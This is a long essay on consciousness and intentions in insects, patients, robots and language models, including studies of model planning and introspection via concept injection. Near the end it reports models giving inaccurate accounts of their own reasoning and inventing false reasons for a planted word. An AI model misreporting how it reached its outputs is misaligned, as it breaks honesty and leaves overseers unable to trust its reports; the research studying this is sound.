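The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024) holds that there is a realistic possibility of consciousness in all vertebrates and many invertebrates "including, at minimum, cephalopod molluscs, decapod crustaceans and insects". Cephalopods include octopuses, and decapods include crabs and crayfish. The declaration goes further than one from 2012, which recognised consciousness in mammals and birds and mentioned octopuses as a possibility. Saying that insect consciousness is a realistic possibility is still a much weaker claim than saying that insects are conscious.

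*Phenomenal interface theory* (2025) objects that the newer declaration relies on behavioural markers without a theory of why they should indicate consciousness. It accepts this approach for deciding whether an animal is conscious, but not for explaining how or why it is conscious. *Insect Consciousness* (2021) is more sceptical and argues that we don't yet know how to think about the question scientifically. Chittka and colleagues accept that the answer is uncertain, but think various lines of evidence make it increasingly probable that insects have some form of experience.

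Whether many weak markers add up to a strong case depends on how independent they are. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that bees are conscious (odds of 1 to 4) and find five behaviours that are each 1.5 times as likely in a conscious animal as in an unconscious one. If the five are independent, we multiply the odds by 1.5 five times, and the probability rises to about 65%. If all five come from a single ability, such as flexible learning, we should multiply only once, which gives about 27%. These numbers are invented, but they show why Birch wants to know which abilities appear and disappear together, and whether masking affects them in the same way.

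### "Not needed" does not mean "absent"

The steering model uses only the activity of a fly's neurons to explain how the fly turns towards its goal, and it would work equally well whether or not the fly was aware of that goal. The steering is therefore about equally likely either way, so observing it should barely change our estimate of whether the fly is aware of its goal.

Jellyfish switch between swimming and feeding when one network inhibits another, which shows that they could switch without being aware, but not that they lack awareness. *Examples of behavioral regulation without awareness as necessary variables* describes this mechanism and infers that we can generally assume that jellyfish have no awareness. We may have other reasons to doubt that they are conscious, such as their lack of a brain, but these need their own defence.

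Some people would appeal to Morgan's Canon, the rule that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one will do. Klein and Barron reply that this assumes experience is a higher process, whereas they think it may be old and widespread. The rule is also better suited to choosing explanations of behaviour than to deciding what else is true of an animal. Zalucki and colleagues question whether subjective experience still helps to explain a behaviour once we know the circuit behind it. We could ask the same about people, but a person reaching for a cup of coffee would still be aware of wanting it even if neuroscientists could explain every step of the movement without mentioning experience.

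The experiments on insects and crustaceans therefore support the claim that a network can select and pursue a goal by a mechanism that does not require awareness. They do not show that an animal with no awareness at all has ever done this. To show that, we would need a sign that any conscious animal must show and that flies lack, and researchers have not agreed on one.

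## Do states that no subject can access count as mental?

Suppose researchers agreed on a sign of conscious access and found that flies lack it. A fly's goal signal would still select a direction and keep the fly walking that way. Philosophers disagree about whether the signal would then be a mental state or just part of a steering mechanism.

We can test their answers on two cases. The first is the bump of activity in a fly's FC2 cells, which encodes where the fly is trying to go. The second is the activity in N.S.'s parietal cortex that specified a shrug or a squeeze hundreds of milliseconds before she felt the urge to move. If flies aren't aware of anything, the fly's goal can never become conscious, whereas within about a second N.S. became aware of an urge to make the specified movement.

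### Could the state become conscious?

In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, Searle (1990) argued that an unconscious state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious, which he called the connection principle. When you are asleep, you still believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the belief counts as mental because you can bring it to mind. Some linguists propose rules of grammar that no speaker could become aware of by introspection, and Searle denied that these are mental.

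His argument, including steps from his later work, goes roughly like this:

1. A mental state that is about something presents it in a particular way, which Searle calls the state's aspectual shape. For example, someone can want water without wanting H2O, although they are the same thing.
2. Facts about behaviour and neurons can't settle which way a state presents its object. Someone who wants water and someone who wants H2O may reach for the same glass.
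3. While a state is unconscious, it consists only of neurons and their activity.
4. So an unconscious state can have an aspectual shape only if it is capable of causing a conscious thought with that shape.
5. So a state that could never become conscious is not mental.

Searle would therefore replace many explanations in cognitive science. He thinks we should say that a neural mechanism produces our behaviour and that the behaviour is useful to us, not that an unconscious rule guides it. He compares this to how evolutionary biology replaced older explanations, such as the idea that a plant turns towards the sun because it wants light.

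On this view, the fly's goal signal is mental only if flies are conscious and could become aware of their goals. But the fly is also a problem for the second premise. In the wind experiment, the fly turned round when the researchers moved the bar, so its goal was a direction relative to the bar rather than to the room. We can tell from its behaviour which of these two ways of specifying the same direction the fly used, without knowing whether it was conscious.

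Searle could reply that behaviour does not settle finer distinctions, such as whether the goal is "where the wind came from" or "this far to the left of the bar". But this would show only that the fly's goal has a rough aspectual shape, not that it has none.

#### Would it be the same state?

N.S.'s plan seems to pass Searle's test easily, because she soon became aware of what she was about to do. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, ask whether the unconscious state itself must be able to become conscious, or whether it is enough that another state with the same content can. They think Searle needs the stronger requirement, because the weaker one is no threat to cognitive science. The rules that speakers supposedly follow unconsciously would meet the weaker one, since a linguist can consciously think about them.

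The trouble with the stronger claim is that a state's effects help determine what kind of state it is. A belief that it will rain differs from a doubt that it will rain partly in what each makes you do. Becoming conscious also changes a state's effects, so it might turn the state into a different one. Fodor and Lepore's example is having a word on the tip of your tongue. You can't say the word, but your guesses are more likely than chance to have the right first letter and number of syllables. One explanation is that your memory of the word is active, but not active enough to be conscious. If so, perhaps the event of having the word on the tip of your tongue couldn't have been the event of remembering it, because the two differ in how active the memory is.

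Fodor and Lepore admit that this objection is technical, but it matters for N.S. Aflalo and colleagues propose that her parietal neurons pass information to other areas, which produce the urge. If so, the parietal activity may never become conscious itself, even though it causes a conscious urge. *Conscious intention* (Mylopoulos, 2015) raises a similar problem for Jesse Prinz's theory that we are conscious only of sensory states. If you become aware of an intention by picturing the action, the picture is conscious but the intention still isn't.

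#### What does "in principle" allow?

Searle accepts that a state can be mental even if repression or brain damage keeps it from becoming conscious. A commentator on his paper used this concession against him, imagining people who want water but have a blockage that keeps them from becoming aware of the desire. We might still call the desire mental because the same brain state can be conscious in us.

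In many English dialects, people pronounce a hard "g" in "finger" but not in "singer". If you tell them that "to bling" means to look under tables, they will call someone who does it a "blinger", to rhyme with "singer". They seem to follow a rule, though they can't find it by introspection. If people more conscious than us had the same brain state and were aware of the rule, then our own lack of awareness would be a blockage, and our rule would be mental after all. By the same reasoning, an unconscious fly's goal would be mental if some other species had the same goal signal and was aware of it. Searle needs to explain why some obstacles merely block access to a state while others make it inaccessible in principle.

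González-Castán (1999), in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*, questions Searle's reason for calling unconscious beliefs mental. According to Searle, your belief about the Eiffel Tower consists only of neurons while you sleep. The neurons that regulate your heartbeat aren't mental, but Searle says the belief is, because its neurons can cause a conscious thought. But a seed can cause a tree, and that doesn't make the seed a tree. González-Castán thinks we could instead say that a sleeper has a neural state that will produce a mental one in the right circumstances.

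Searle, whom González-Castán quotes, answers that "Talk of unconscious mental states is talk of the causal powers of the system". This would let us call N.S.'s parietal activity mental if it can cause a conscious intention. But "mental" then describes what the activity can cause, and the activity itself is just as a neuroscientist would describe it.

### Beliefs and desires in a bee

Carruthers (2004), in *On Being Simple Minded*, separates having a mind from being conscious, and argues that ants and bees have minds. His argument is roughly this:

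1. A creature has a mind if it has beliefs, which carry information about the world, and desires, which set goals, and if these combine to produce its actions.
2. The beliefs and desires must be distinct states, built from parts, and must affect behaviour because of how they are built.
3. The best explanation of how bees find their way around includes states like these.
4. So bees have minds.

A bee that has found nectar can use what it has learned about the location to fly home, to return later, or to direct other bees there by dancing. The same information serves several goals, which suggests that the information and the goals are separate states, unlike in a reflex. None of this requires experience. *On Being Simple Minded* treats whether bees are phenomenally conscious as a separate question, and cites Carruthers's earlier work for the answer that they aren't.

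Carruthers doesn't think all complicated behaviour meets his criteria. *Invertebrate Minds* describes the Australian digger wasp, which builds a tower topped with a bell to protect her eggs from a parasitic wasp. She guides each stage by perception and follows a simple rule for when to stop, but she can't make even a minor repair. Such an animal may be incapable of anything like planning.

The fly's steering circuit is an intermediate case between the wasp and the bee. Its heading and goal signals can change independently, and the turn depends on both, much as an action depends on a belief and a desire. But the circuit only compares two angles. To show that a fly has beliefs and desires in Carruthers's sense, we would need evidence from more of its behaviour, such as the sensitivity to consequences and current value that Heyes and Dickinson looked for.

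N.S. clearly has beliefs, desires and plans, and Carruthers's criteria don't require all of them to be conscious. Her parietal activity depended on whether she had chosen to take part and on which movement the cue indicated. This is some evidence that the activity combined with her other knowledge and desires, as an unconscious intention should.

#### Do bees have concepts?

In *Do honeybees have concepts?*, Aguilera Dreyse (2011) argues that Carruthers gives no convincing grounds for thinking that bees have concepts. One reason is the generality constraint, the requirement that a thinker be able to recombine her concepts freely. If you can think that the nectar is by the tree and that the hive is by the river, you should also be able to think that the hive is by the tree. A bee might have information about nectar and about the hive but be able to use each only in certain combinations. Carruthers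 had already argued in 2009 that a creature need only be able to recombine some of its concepts. We can test how flexibly bees recombine information, but how much flexibility a concept requires is partly a decision about how to use the word.

Calvo Garzón raises a different objection in *On the Cognitive Architecture of Insects and Other Information-Processing Systems*. He argues that if ants and bees have minds, as Carruthers claims, then plants do too. He takes this as a reason to reject Carruthers's view, and attributes the problem to its concept of cognitive architecture. Carruthers could answer that plants don't have separate beliefs and desires with parts that recombine. But he would then need evidence that bees have such states, not just that they adjust their behaviour to their surroundings.

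### Does a thermostat want the room to be warm?

Daniel Dennett thinks we can tell whether an animal has beliefs and desires without looking inside it. We take what he calls the intentional stance when we assume that something has the beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predict that it will act rationally on them. If these predictions are reliable, he thinks the thing really has those beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them than being predictable in this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* lists this among four prominent arguments for thought and reason in animals.

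If a system has thoughts whenever assuming them lets us predict its behaviour, then thermostats have thoughts too. If we assume that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes it is at 18, we can predict that it will turn on the heating. Dennett accepts that there is no sharp line between a thermostat and a person. But we gain very little by describing a thermostat this way, because a description of how it works is just as simple, and many other interpretations fit it equally well. If we gave it more ways to sense the room and act on it, fewer interpretations would fit, and its behaviour would become harder to predict without talking about what it wants.

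#### Are the patterns real?

"Real patterns" (Dennett, 1991) argues that an intention is a pattern in behaviour, and that a pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. On this view, intentions don't exist only in the mind of the person making the prediction, even if we attribute them only to predict behaviour.

Suppose we record whether a fly turns left or right on 1,000 occasions. If both turns are equally common and we see no pattern, we need one bit for each turn, or 1,000 bits. If the fly turns towards a particular direction 90% of the time, we need about 9 bits to specify that direction to the nearest degree and about 469 bits to record which turns were exceptions. That makes 478 bits, less than half as many. If the fly turned towards that direction only half the time, specifying the direction would save nothing. This invented example shows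 why the pattern doesn't depend on who is watching.

However, a thermostat's behaviour would probably compress even better, because it is more regular. We would also compress the fly's behaviour just as much by saying that it "reduces the angle between its heading and a stored direction" instead of "wants to go east". Dennett's reply therefore shows that a goal can be a real feature of behaviour, but not that we have to describe it in mental terms.

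On Dennett's view, the fly has a goal if assuming one helps us predict what it does. The FC2 cells help explain why the prediction works, but we could make the prediction without knowing about them. Similarly, the intention to shrug belongs to N.S., not to her parietal cortex. A computer that predicts her movements from her neurons isn't taking the intentional stance, because it assumes nothing about what would be rational for her to do.

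### A representation with the right job

Realists about representation require more than successful prediction. *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality* (Morgan and Piccinini, 2017) defends the view that to believe or want something is to have an internal representation that plays the appropriate role. A belief that the light is on and a desire for it to be on represent the same situation but play different roles. If the light is off, the belief should change, whereas the desire leads you to turn the light on.

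The fly's brain has a simple version of both belief and desire. When the bar jumped, the heading bump changed to match, as a belief should. The goal bump stayed where it was and the fly turned back, as we would expect if the bump were a desire. The laser experiment supports this interpretation, because moving the goal bump changed the fly's course. Unlike Dennett's approach, this experiment can distinguish a fly with an internal goal from one that merely behaves as if it had one.

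Morgan and Piccinini warn that even plants, which they take to be mindless, contain representations in this sense. Neuroscientists therefore still have to work out which representations are distinctively mental. They must explain, among other things, how we can want something that doesn't exist, such as a martini that gives eternal life. The fly's circuit does little to explain this, because its goals are directions and every direction exists.

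N.S.'s parietal activity represented a particular movement and led to it, so it is a good candidate for an intention. But Bougou and colleagues found that many parietal neurons respond to an action whether a person intends it or sees someone else do it. The content can be the same in both cases, so a realist also has to show that the activity plays the role of an intention.

Morgan and Piccinini set consciousness aside, though they acknowledge a long tradition of philosophers who think that mental states can't be about anything without it. A realist can therefore accept mental states that no subject can access, but has not shown that Searle is wrong to reject them.

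#### Something less than an intention

We can ascribe something between a full intention and no mental state at all. Brozzo, in *Ascribing Proto-Intentions*, notes that a mechanical arm's movement can be directed at picking up a teacup without the arm having any mental state. A person's intention, by contrast, should be consistent with her other intentions and beliefs, so it is irrational to intend to be ready in fifteen minutes while believing you need half an hour.

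Brozzo proposes that when we understand what others are doing, we may ascribe "proto-intentions" to them, which have to meet such standards only within a particular context. Brozzo's theory is about how observers understand actions, but the category might also suit the fly. The fly's steering circuit may be limited to one goal at a time, but nothing in the circuit checks that goal against anything else the fly has learned.

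### Is there an intention in the brain to find?

Sebo Uithol and colleagues doubt that neuroscientists will find intentions in the brain. Kalis (2019) summarises their argument in *No Intentions in the Brain*. We usually think of an intention as a single, fairly abstract state that starts an action and stays the same until the action is done. Your intention to eat an apple, for example, doesn't specify which apple or how you will pick it up. But activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region associated with controlling actions, keeps changing and reflects details of the situation. Uithol and colleagues conclude that the concept of intention is of little use for studying how we control actions.

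The fly is a surprisingly good counterexample if we extend their argument to all brains. Its FC2 signal isn't tied to a particular movement and lasts while the fly corrects its course. But the signal sometimes drifts, so it may not be the lasting state either. N.S.'s parietal activity fits the traditional description less well, because it encoded a specific movement and some of its neurons changed over time. Still, the patterns that rose before her urge had first appeared when she saw the cue.

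#### Intentions as patterns in a life

Kalis accepts the evidence from Uithol and colleagues but thinks that they, like most neuroscientists, are looking for the wrong thing. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, she argues that when we say what someone intends, we say what they are committed to doing, partly so that people know what to expect of each other. For example, it is true that Charles intends to go to a party next week if enough of a pattern is present, such as making preparations, keeping the evening free, looking forward to it, and answering questions about it in certain ways. No single item is essential. If he keeps saying he will go but does nothing about it, there may be no fact about whether he intends to.

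The pattern extends over time and beyond his brain, so no momentary brain state could be his intention. Kalis adds that the pattern makes it true that he has an intention, but is not itself the intention. In her view, having an intention is more like having a trait, such as a quick temper, than owning an object, such as a car.

On this account, neither the fly's goal signal nor N.S.'s parietal activity is an intention. N.S. does intend to do the task, because she has agreed to it, pays attention to the cues and moves when she is supposed to. The fly also shows a pattern over time, but nobody can hold it to a commitment. Kalis doesn't require people to know their own intentions. You can say you intend to mow the lawn and be wrong, and perhaps you can also have an intention that other people notice before you do.

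If intentions aren't states, as Kalis argues, they can't cause actions, so she needs another explanation of how a commitment affects what we do. She suggests that the person as a whole causes the action, but concedes that this kind of causation is just as contested. Her argument also doesn't undermine the fly experiments, because moving the FC2 bump changes where the fly goes whether or not we call the bump an intention.

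### A thought as a question and an answer

*Conscious and nonconscious thought* (Shadlen, 2026) describes what an unconscious thought might consist of. Suppose a light on a smoke detector flashes while you are concentrating on reciting the alphabet backwards, and you don't notice it. Neurons in your visual cortex respond briefly. Neurons in parietal and frontal areas may then evaluate a possible action, which Shadlen expresses as the question "Might I look there?" If the answer is yes, some of these neurons keep firing after the flash has gone. You are now ready to look there, even if you never do. Shadlen calls this readiness a provisional intention, and he thinks the question and the provisional intention together make up a thought.

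He illustrates the two parts with two fictional patients. Joy has damage to her right visual cortex, so things on her left look dim, and she knows something is wrong. Bob has damage to his right parietal cortex. He doesn't complain of blindness, but he ignores things on his left. When he names the shops on a familiar street, he leaves out those on the left, but he can name them if he imagines standing at the other end. Shadlen's explanation is that Joy's brain still evaluates whether to look left but gets poor information, whereas Bob's no longer evaluates this, so he doesn't notice that anything is missing.

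According to Shadlen, a thought becomes conscious when you form a provisional intention to report it to a mind like your own. You don't have to say anything, and the other mind can be your own future self. A carpenter might use a drill skilfully without thinking about it consciously, but to describe it to someone across the table, she has to represent it as an object they can both refer to.

Shadlen's evidence for unconscious thoughts is indirect. The persistent firing he shows comes from a task in which an animal has to remember a flash and then look towards it, and he says that applying this to an unnoticed flash is an extrapolation. He also makes a logical mistake about the common assumption that if people can't report something, they aren't conscious of it. He says this is equivalent to the claim that if people can report something, they are conscious of it, but it is equivalent to the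 claim that if people are conscious of something, they can report it. The claim that reporting implies consciousness might be true, but it needs a separate argument.

N.S. seems to fit his account well, and he would probably call the plan in her parietal neurons a nonconscious thought. But Libet's task is a poor test of what makes the plan conscious, because participants know from the start that they will have to report their urge.

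#### Nonconscious thoughts that feel like something

Shadlen suggests that some nonconscious thoughts have "weak phenomenology", a sparse sense of what it is like to be poised to act on something. Block would call such a thought phenomenally conscious, even though the person can't report it.

Weak phenomenology depends on keeping track of where information came from and how it would change if the animal acted. Shadlen thinks this is plausible in animals that can't think about other minds. A fly might therefore have it, if its brain keeps track of both. But as he acknowledges, his account doesn't explain why keeping track of information should feel like anything.

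### Why the fly seems to want something

When we watch a fly turn back to its course again and again, we easily feel that it wants to get somewhere and is aware of wanting it. In *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, Kim and Chong (2026) study the quick inferences we make from what someone can do to what they experience. For example, if you can pick up a cup and describe its colour, you will conclude that you consciously see it.

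Blindsight suggests that such inferences can be wrong, but Kim and Chong argue that researchers have exaggerated the problem by allowing only yes or no answers when they ask people whether they saw something. In some studies, blindsight seemed to disappear when patients could choose from four levels, ranging from no experience to a clear one. In another, people who denied noticing an unexpected object could still tell its location, colour and shape, so they may have been partly aware of it. Kim and Chong don't deny that unconscious perception exists, but they think it is less common than many studies suggest.

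In N.S.'s case, a state that seems inaccessible may be only faintly accessible. So if researchers interrupted her to ask about her next movement, they should let her answer that she had a vague idea of it.

Kim and Chong's argument doesn't give us much reason to trust our intuitions about the fly. They think our intuitions about our own awareness are fairly accurate because we correct them through experience. If you expect to be able to grasp a cup and then miss it, you learn that you needed to see it more clearly. You can learn this because you have both your experience of the cup and the result of reaching for it. With a fly we have only the result, so we have never been able to check our guesses about its experience. Kim and Chong mainly discuss people's awareness of what they see, not whether other creatures are conscious.

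### How much of the dispute is about words?

Most of these works appeared before the experiments on the fly and N.S., so the verdicts below come from applying each view's criteria.

| View | The fly's goal signal | N.S.'s parietal activity before the urge |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Mental only if the fly could become aware of it | Mental if it could become conscious, or perhaps if it can cause a conscious intention |
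| Carruthers | Not enough for a mind without beliefs and desires that combine | Could be an unconscious intention |
| Dennett | The fly has a goal if assuming one predicts its behaviour | The intention belongs to N.S., not to her neurons |
| Morgan and Piccinini | A representation, but perhaps not a mental one | A better candidate for a mental representation |
| Uithol and colleagues | Fits the traditional idea of an intention quite well | Fits it only partly |
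| Kalis | Not an intention | Not an intention, though N.S. has one |
| Shadlen | A nonconscious thought if the fly's brain evaluates possible actions | A nonconscious thought until she intends to report it |

We can find out which disagreements are verbal by dropping the words "mental" and "intention" and seeing what is left. Searle and a realist could agree about everything the FC2 cells do. If they disagreed only about whether to call the result mental, their disagreement would be verbal. But Searle also denies that states that can't become conscious really represent anything. That disagreement remains without the two words, and the fly's response to the moving bar is some evidence against him.

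Kalis and Uithol disagree less than they seem to. They accept the same evidence about the prefrontal cortex but differ over whether to reserve the word "intention" for something other than a brain state. Kalis has a deeper disagreement with realists about whether intentions cause actions, and more recordings probably won't settle it.

Other disagreements depend on facts that researchers could discover. Carruthers and his critics disagree about how freely bees recombine what they know, which researchers could test. Shadlen's account suggests that people are less aware of their plans when they have no reason to report them. Researchers could test this too, although asking people about a plan might itself make them aware of it.

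Two people can expect the same result from every experiment so far on the fly's goal signal, even if one calls it an intention and the other calls it a steering signal. Their disagreement would matter if calling it an intention led the first person to also expect the fly to plan a route around a wall, or to use its goal to decide which odour to approach.

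## What follows for robots and language models?

If a wall blocks a fly's goal direction, the steering circuit can only keep signalling a turn towards the wall. Cruse and Schilling (2013), in *How and to what end may consciousness contribute to action?*, describe an artificial network, reaCog, that can search for another action when its usual behaviour fails. They use it to test what psychologists and philosophers mean by words such as "intention", without claiming that it is conscious. Because they know every connection in the network, they can check whether it meets a given definition. If it meets one too easily, the definition may be missing something.

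### A six-legged robot that gets stuck

reaCog controls a robot modelled on a stick insect, with three joints in each leg and four more degrees of freedom along the body. Each leg has its own small controller, which contains one network for swinging the leg through the air and another for pushing against the ground. Neighbouring legs exchange a few signals about what they are doing. Nobody programmed a gait into the robot. Its stepping patterns come from these local rules and from the legs' contact with the ground.

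An artificial neuron called a motivation unit sets how much each network contributes by multiplying its output. The units for swinging and pushing inhibit each other, so a leg does only one at a time. Contact with the ground switches it to pushing. Higher-level units for "walk", "forward" and "backward" excite the units they need. The combination of active units also affects how the robot responds to its sensors, so the same signal can have different effects when a leg is in the air or on the ground.

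Another network represents the body. In normal walking, it works like a puppet. The controller pulls the puppet forward by the head, the puppet's legs follow, and the real joints copy their movements. The same network can also serve as a forward model, which predicts how the body would move.

Suppose that five of the legs happen to be well forward and the right hind leg is far back. If the hind leg lifts, nothing supports the rear of the body and the robot may fall backwards. The right middle leg could prevent this by stepping back, but the controller normally allows backward steps only when the whole robot is walking backwards. A "problem detector", which might respond to the load on the legs, then starts a search:

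1. An extra layer of the network contains a partner for each motivation unit. Units that are already active inhibit their partners, which leaves the behaviours that don't belong to the current situation.
2. Random activity makes the remaining partners compete until one wins and switches on its motivation unit.
3. A switch disconnects the motor commands from the real legs and sends them to the body model, which simulates the movement.
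4. If the simulation solves the problem, the robot carries out the movement. If not, the search continues.

*ReaCog, a Minimal Cognitive Controller Based on Recruitment of Reactive Systems* (2017) describes tests of this method on a simulated robot. The search is random but favours some parts of the body over others, so the robot doesn't have to try every movement it knows.

### Does the robot intend to free itself?

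Cruse and Schilling argue that reaCog has intentions, partly using Pacherie's definitions. In later work they compared the selection of ordinary leg movements to her motor intentions and the choice of a new movement to her present-directed intentions. They accepted that the robot has no future-directed intentions. A motivation unit selects an action and keeps the robot doing it, so it meets the functional definition of an intention. reaCog can also predict an action's outcome before carrying it out, which the fly's steering circuit doesn't do.

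The goal of getting unstuck is harder to find in the network. The detector signals that something is wrong, and the search ends when a simulated movement would stop that signal. This process doesn't have to represent the position the robot is trying to reach.

They also credit reaCog with some aspects of access consciousness, leaving aside whether it experiences anything. It can plan ahead and guide new actions. They add that its memories are globally accessible, because the extra layer can select any of its stored movements. But it can't report its internal states in words, and they don't think it has metacognition, the ability to represent its own mental processes.

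The claim about global access seems the weakest. In global workspace theory, many systems can use the same piece of information, whereas reaCog has one system that can choose among different movements. When the extra layer selects a backward step, the body model and the leg use that choice, but reaCog has no separate system for reasoning or speech that could also use it.

In *The "Bottom-Up" Approach to Mental Life*, Gutknecht supports this line of research but proposes three conditions for it. Researchers need criteria for when a robot's behaviour is relevantly similar to an animal's. The mechanism has to be biologically plausible. Researchers also have to explain how the parts produce the property they are studying.

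Gutknecht illustrates the first condition with happiness. Cruse and Schilling had suggested that if the problem detector were less sensitive, the robot would take more risks, as happy people do. Gutknecht replies that this is evidence of something like happiness only if the robot's risk-taking is the same kind as a happy person's. A robot with a broken detector would also take more risks. Intentions raise the same difficulty, because many devices select an action and continue with it, so we have to decide which further similarities to a person matter.

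He is less worried about plausibility, since reaCog is supposed to show how functions combine, not how real neurons fire. His third condition could become a problem as robots grow more complicated. Researchers who look for properties that nobody deliberately built in may end up with a machine they understand no better than a brain.

### An intention that ends when its goal is met

The fly did least well on the fourth test, because its goal remained after it had turned the right way. *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent* (Tekülve and Schöner, 2024) presents a network in which an intention switches itself off. The network controls a simulated vehicle with an arm, in a virtual world of coloured blocks and paint buckets. The vehicle learns which colour a given paint produces on a given block, then uses this knowledge to produce the colours its designers gave it as goals.

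Each intention is paired with a representation of its condition of satisfaction, the state of the world that would fulfil it. When the vehicle intends to drive somewhere, one group of artificial neurons represents the destination and another compares it with the vehicle's position. If the two locations match, the condition of satisfaction becomes active and inhibits the intention.

A simplified version of their equation, for a single unit, shows how an intention can outlast its cause and still end at the right time:

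τ du/dt = −u + h + s + w f(u)

Here u is the unit's activity, τ sets how fast it changes, h is its resting level and s is the input from other units. The output f(u) is 0 when u is below zero and 1 when it is above, and w is how strongly the unit excites itself.

Suppose h is −5 and w is 6. With no input, u stays at −5 and the intention is off. An input of 6 pushes u towards 1, and once it passes zero, the unit excites itself and u rises to 7. When the input stops, u falls only to 1, so the intention persists. Then the vehicle arrives, and the condition of satisfaction sends an input of −3. This pushes u towards −2, but as soon as u drops below zero, the self-excitation stops and u falls to −8. With the intention off, the condition of satisfaction loses its input and switches off too, so u returns to −5.

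These numbers are invented. Some of the robot's intentions instead depend on continuing input from a higher-level intention. Tekülve and Schöner also include a condition of dissatisfaction for attempts that fail. If the vehicle tries to recall where it saw a suitable object and nothing in its memory matches, this condition ends the attempt and the vehicle starts exploring.

The network passes all four tests, as we would expect, because its designers wanted it to hold and complete intentions. They borrow much of their vocabulary from Searle, who would presumably deny that the vehicle has any mental states, since none of its states could become conscious. But they use his terms to organise their model, which doesn't depend on his views about consciousness.

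### Planning a rhyme

Language models are closer to the machines Gutknecht worried about. A language model is a large artificial network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and companies usually train it further to act as an assistant. Nobody designs its internal representations by hand, but researchers can record all of its activity, change one part, and run it again from exactly the same starting point, which they could never do with N.S. They can also ask it what it is doing.

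In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. The first line was about a carrot and ended in "grab it". Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they added a representation of "green", the line ended in "green".

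The model therefore had a planned word before it wrote the line, and changing that word changed the line. This resembles moving the goal bump in a fly's brain, except that the model also had to find words that would lead sensibly to the new ending. It is harder to tell whether fulfilling the plan ended it, because the line was over by then anyway.

The same research showed that a model can be wrong about how it reached an answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described adding the units and carrying the one, the method taught in school. People also give plausible explanations that don't match the causes of their behaviour. But the model may have been answering the slightly different question of how to add two numbers,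 and carrying the one is a good answer to that.

The rhyming experiment would be a good place to try the interruption proposed for N.S. Researchers could stop the model after the first line and ask how the next one will end. An observer might guess "rabbit" from the word "carrot", so the researchers should first plant a less likely word, such as "green". If the model then named "green" and an observer who saw only the first line did not, the model would have some access to its plan.

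### Can a model notice a planted thought?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) used planted words to test introspection more generally. Language models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so a model could describe its own convincingly without examining its internal states. To find out whether its reports depend on those states, a researcher has to know what the states are.

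Lindsey recorded a model's activity as it was about to answer a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern that stood for bread. He told the model that he might inject a thought into its activity, added the pattern in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it had detected a thought before it had mentioned the concept. If it had mentioned the concept first, it might have worked out the answer from what it had just written.

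Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with 50 different words, with the pattern injected at the most effective strength about two-thirds of the way through the network. It made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection. These rates are for models from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

The model may have been cautious, like Yoshida and Isa's monkeys. If we use the same simple account of detection and assume a false-alarm rate of 1%, a hit rate of 20% means a sensitivity of about 1.5. At that sensitivity, the model could tell which of two passages contained an injection about 85% of the time. This is only a rough estimate, but it shows that a model that usually answers no may still have a fair amount of information about the injection.

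#### Is this introspection?

An injection might just disrupt the model and make it answer yes more often. Lindsey tested a version of this explanation by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and it did not say yes more often. *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post prompted by a similar worry, re-examines the effect in open models.

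But the wording of the question matters a lot. When he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. A yes alone is therefore poor evidence of introspection.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) replicated the basic effect in large open-source models but interprets it more modestly. The models could detect that something was unusual even when they couldn't reliably identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple, and came sooner than right ones. This suggests that the models first detect an anomaly and then work out its content, sometimes by making it up.

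Lindsey's results partly fit this account. Random patterns with no known meaning also led Opus 4.1 to report a thought in 9 of 100 trials, though only at a much higher strength. The words it named had no obvious connection to one another. But it often named real concepts correctly, so at least some information about content reaches its reports.

Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also report moderate detection rates with no false alarms across a variety of prompts. The effect was strongest when a model played the assistant character that its later training had produced. This agrees with Lindsey's finding that models without such training reported injections no more often when one was present than when there was none. Lindsey also worked on the Macar and Yang study, so Lederman and Mahowald's replication is more independent.

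Lindsey thinks real introspection requires a model to represent the fact that it has a thought before reporting it, so an accurate report that depends on the state it describes is not enough. If a researcher stimulates a model to say "love" and asks what it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" because of the stimulation, without having recognised any thought beforehand. Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence that models first represent the fact that they have a thought.

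#### "Did you mean to say that?"

Another of Lindsey's experiments concerns intentions more directly. He asked a model to say the first word that came to mind after reading a sentence, but he himself put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually said it was an accident.

When an experimenter injected the pattern for "bread" into Opus 4.1 before the word appeared, the model more often said it had meant to say the word, and invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the pattern after the word did not have the same effect. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer depended partly on its activity before the word appeared.

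Compared with the arithmetic example, this is better evidence that a model's account of its behaviour can depend on a relevant internal state. But the researchers planted that state, much as Desmurget and colleagues produced desires with an electrode, and the reason the model gave was false. A model may draw on something like an earlier intention without being able to tell where it came from.

The most effective injections in this experiment were also in a different part of the network from those in the detection experiment. Detecting an unusual thought and recognising one's own intended words may therefore be separate abilities.

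### What a model is ready to say

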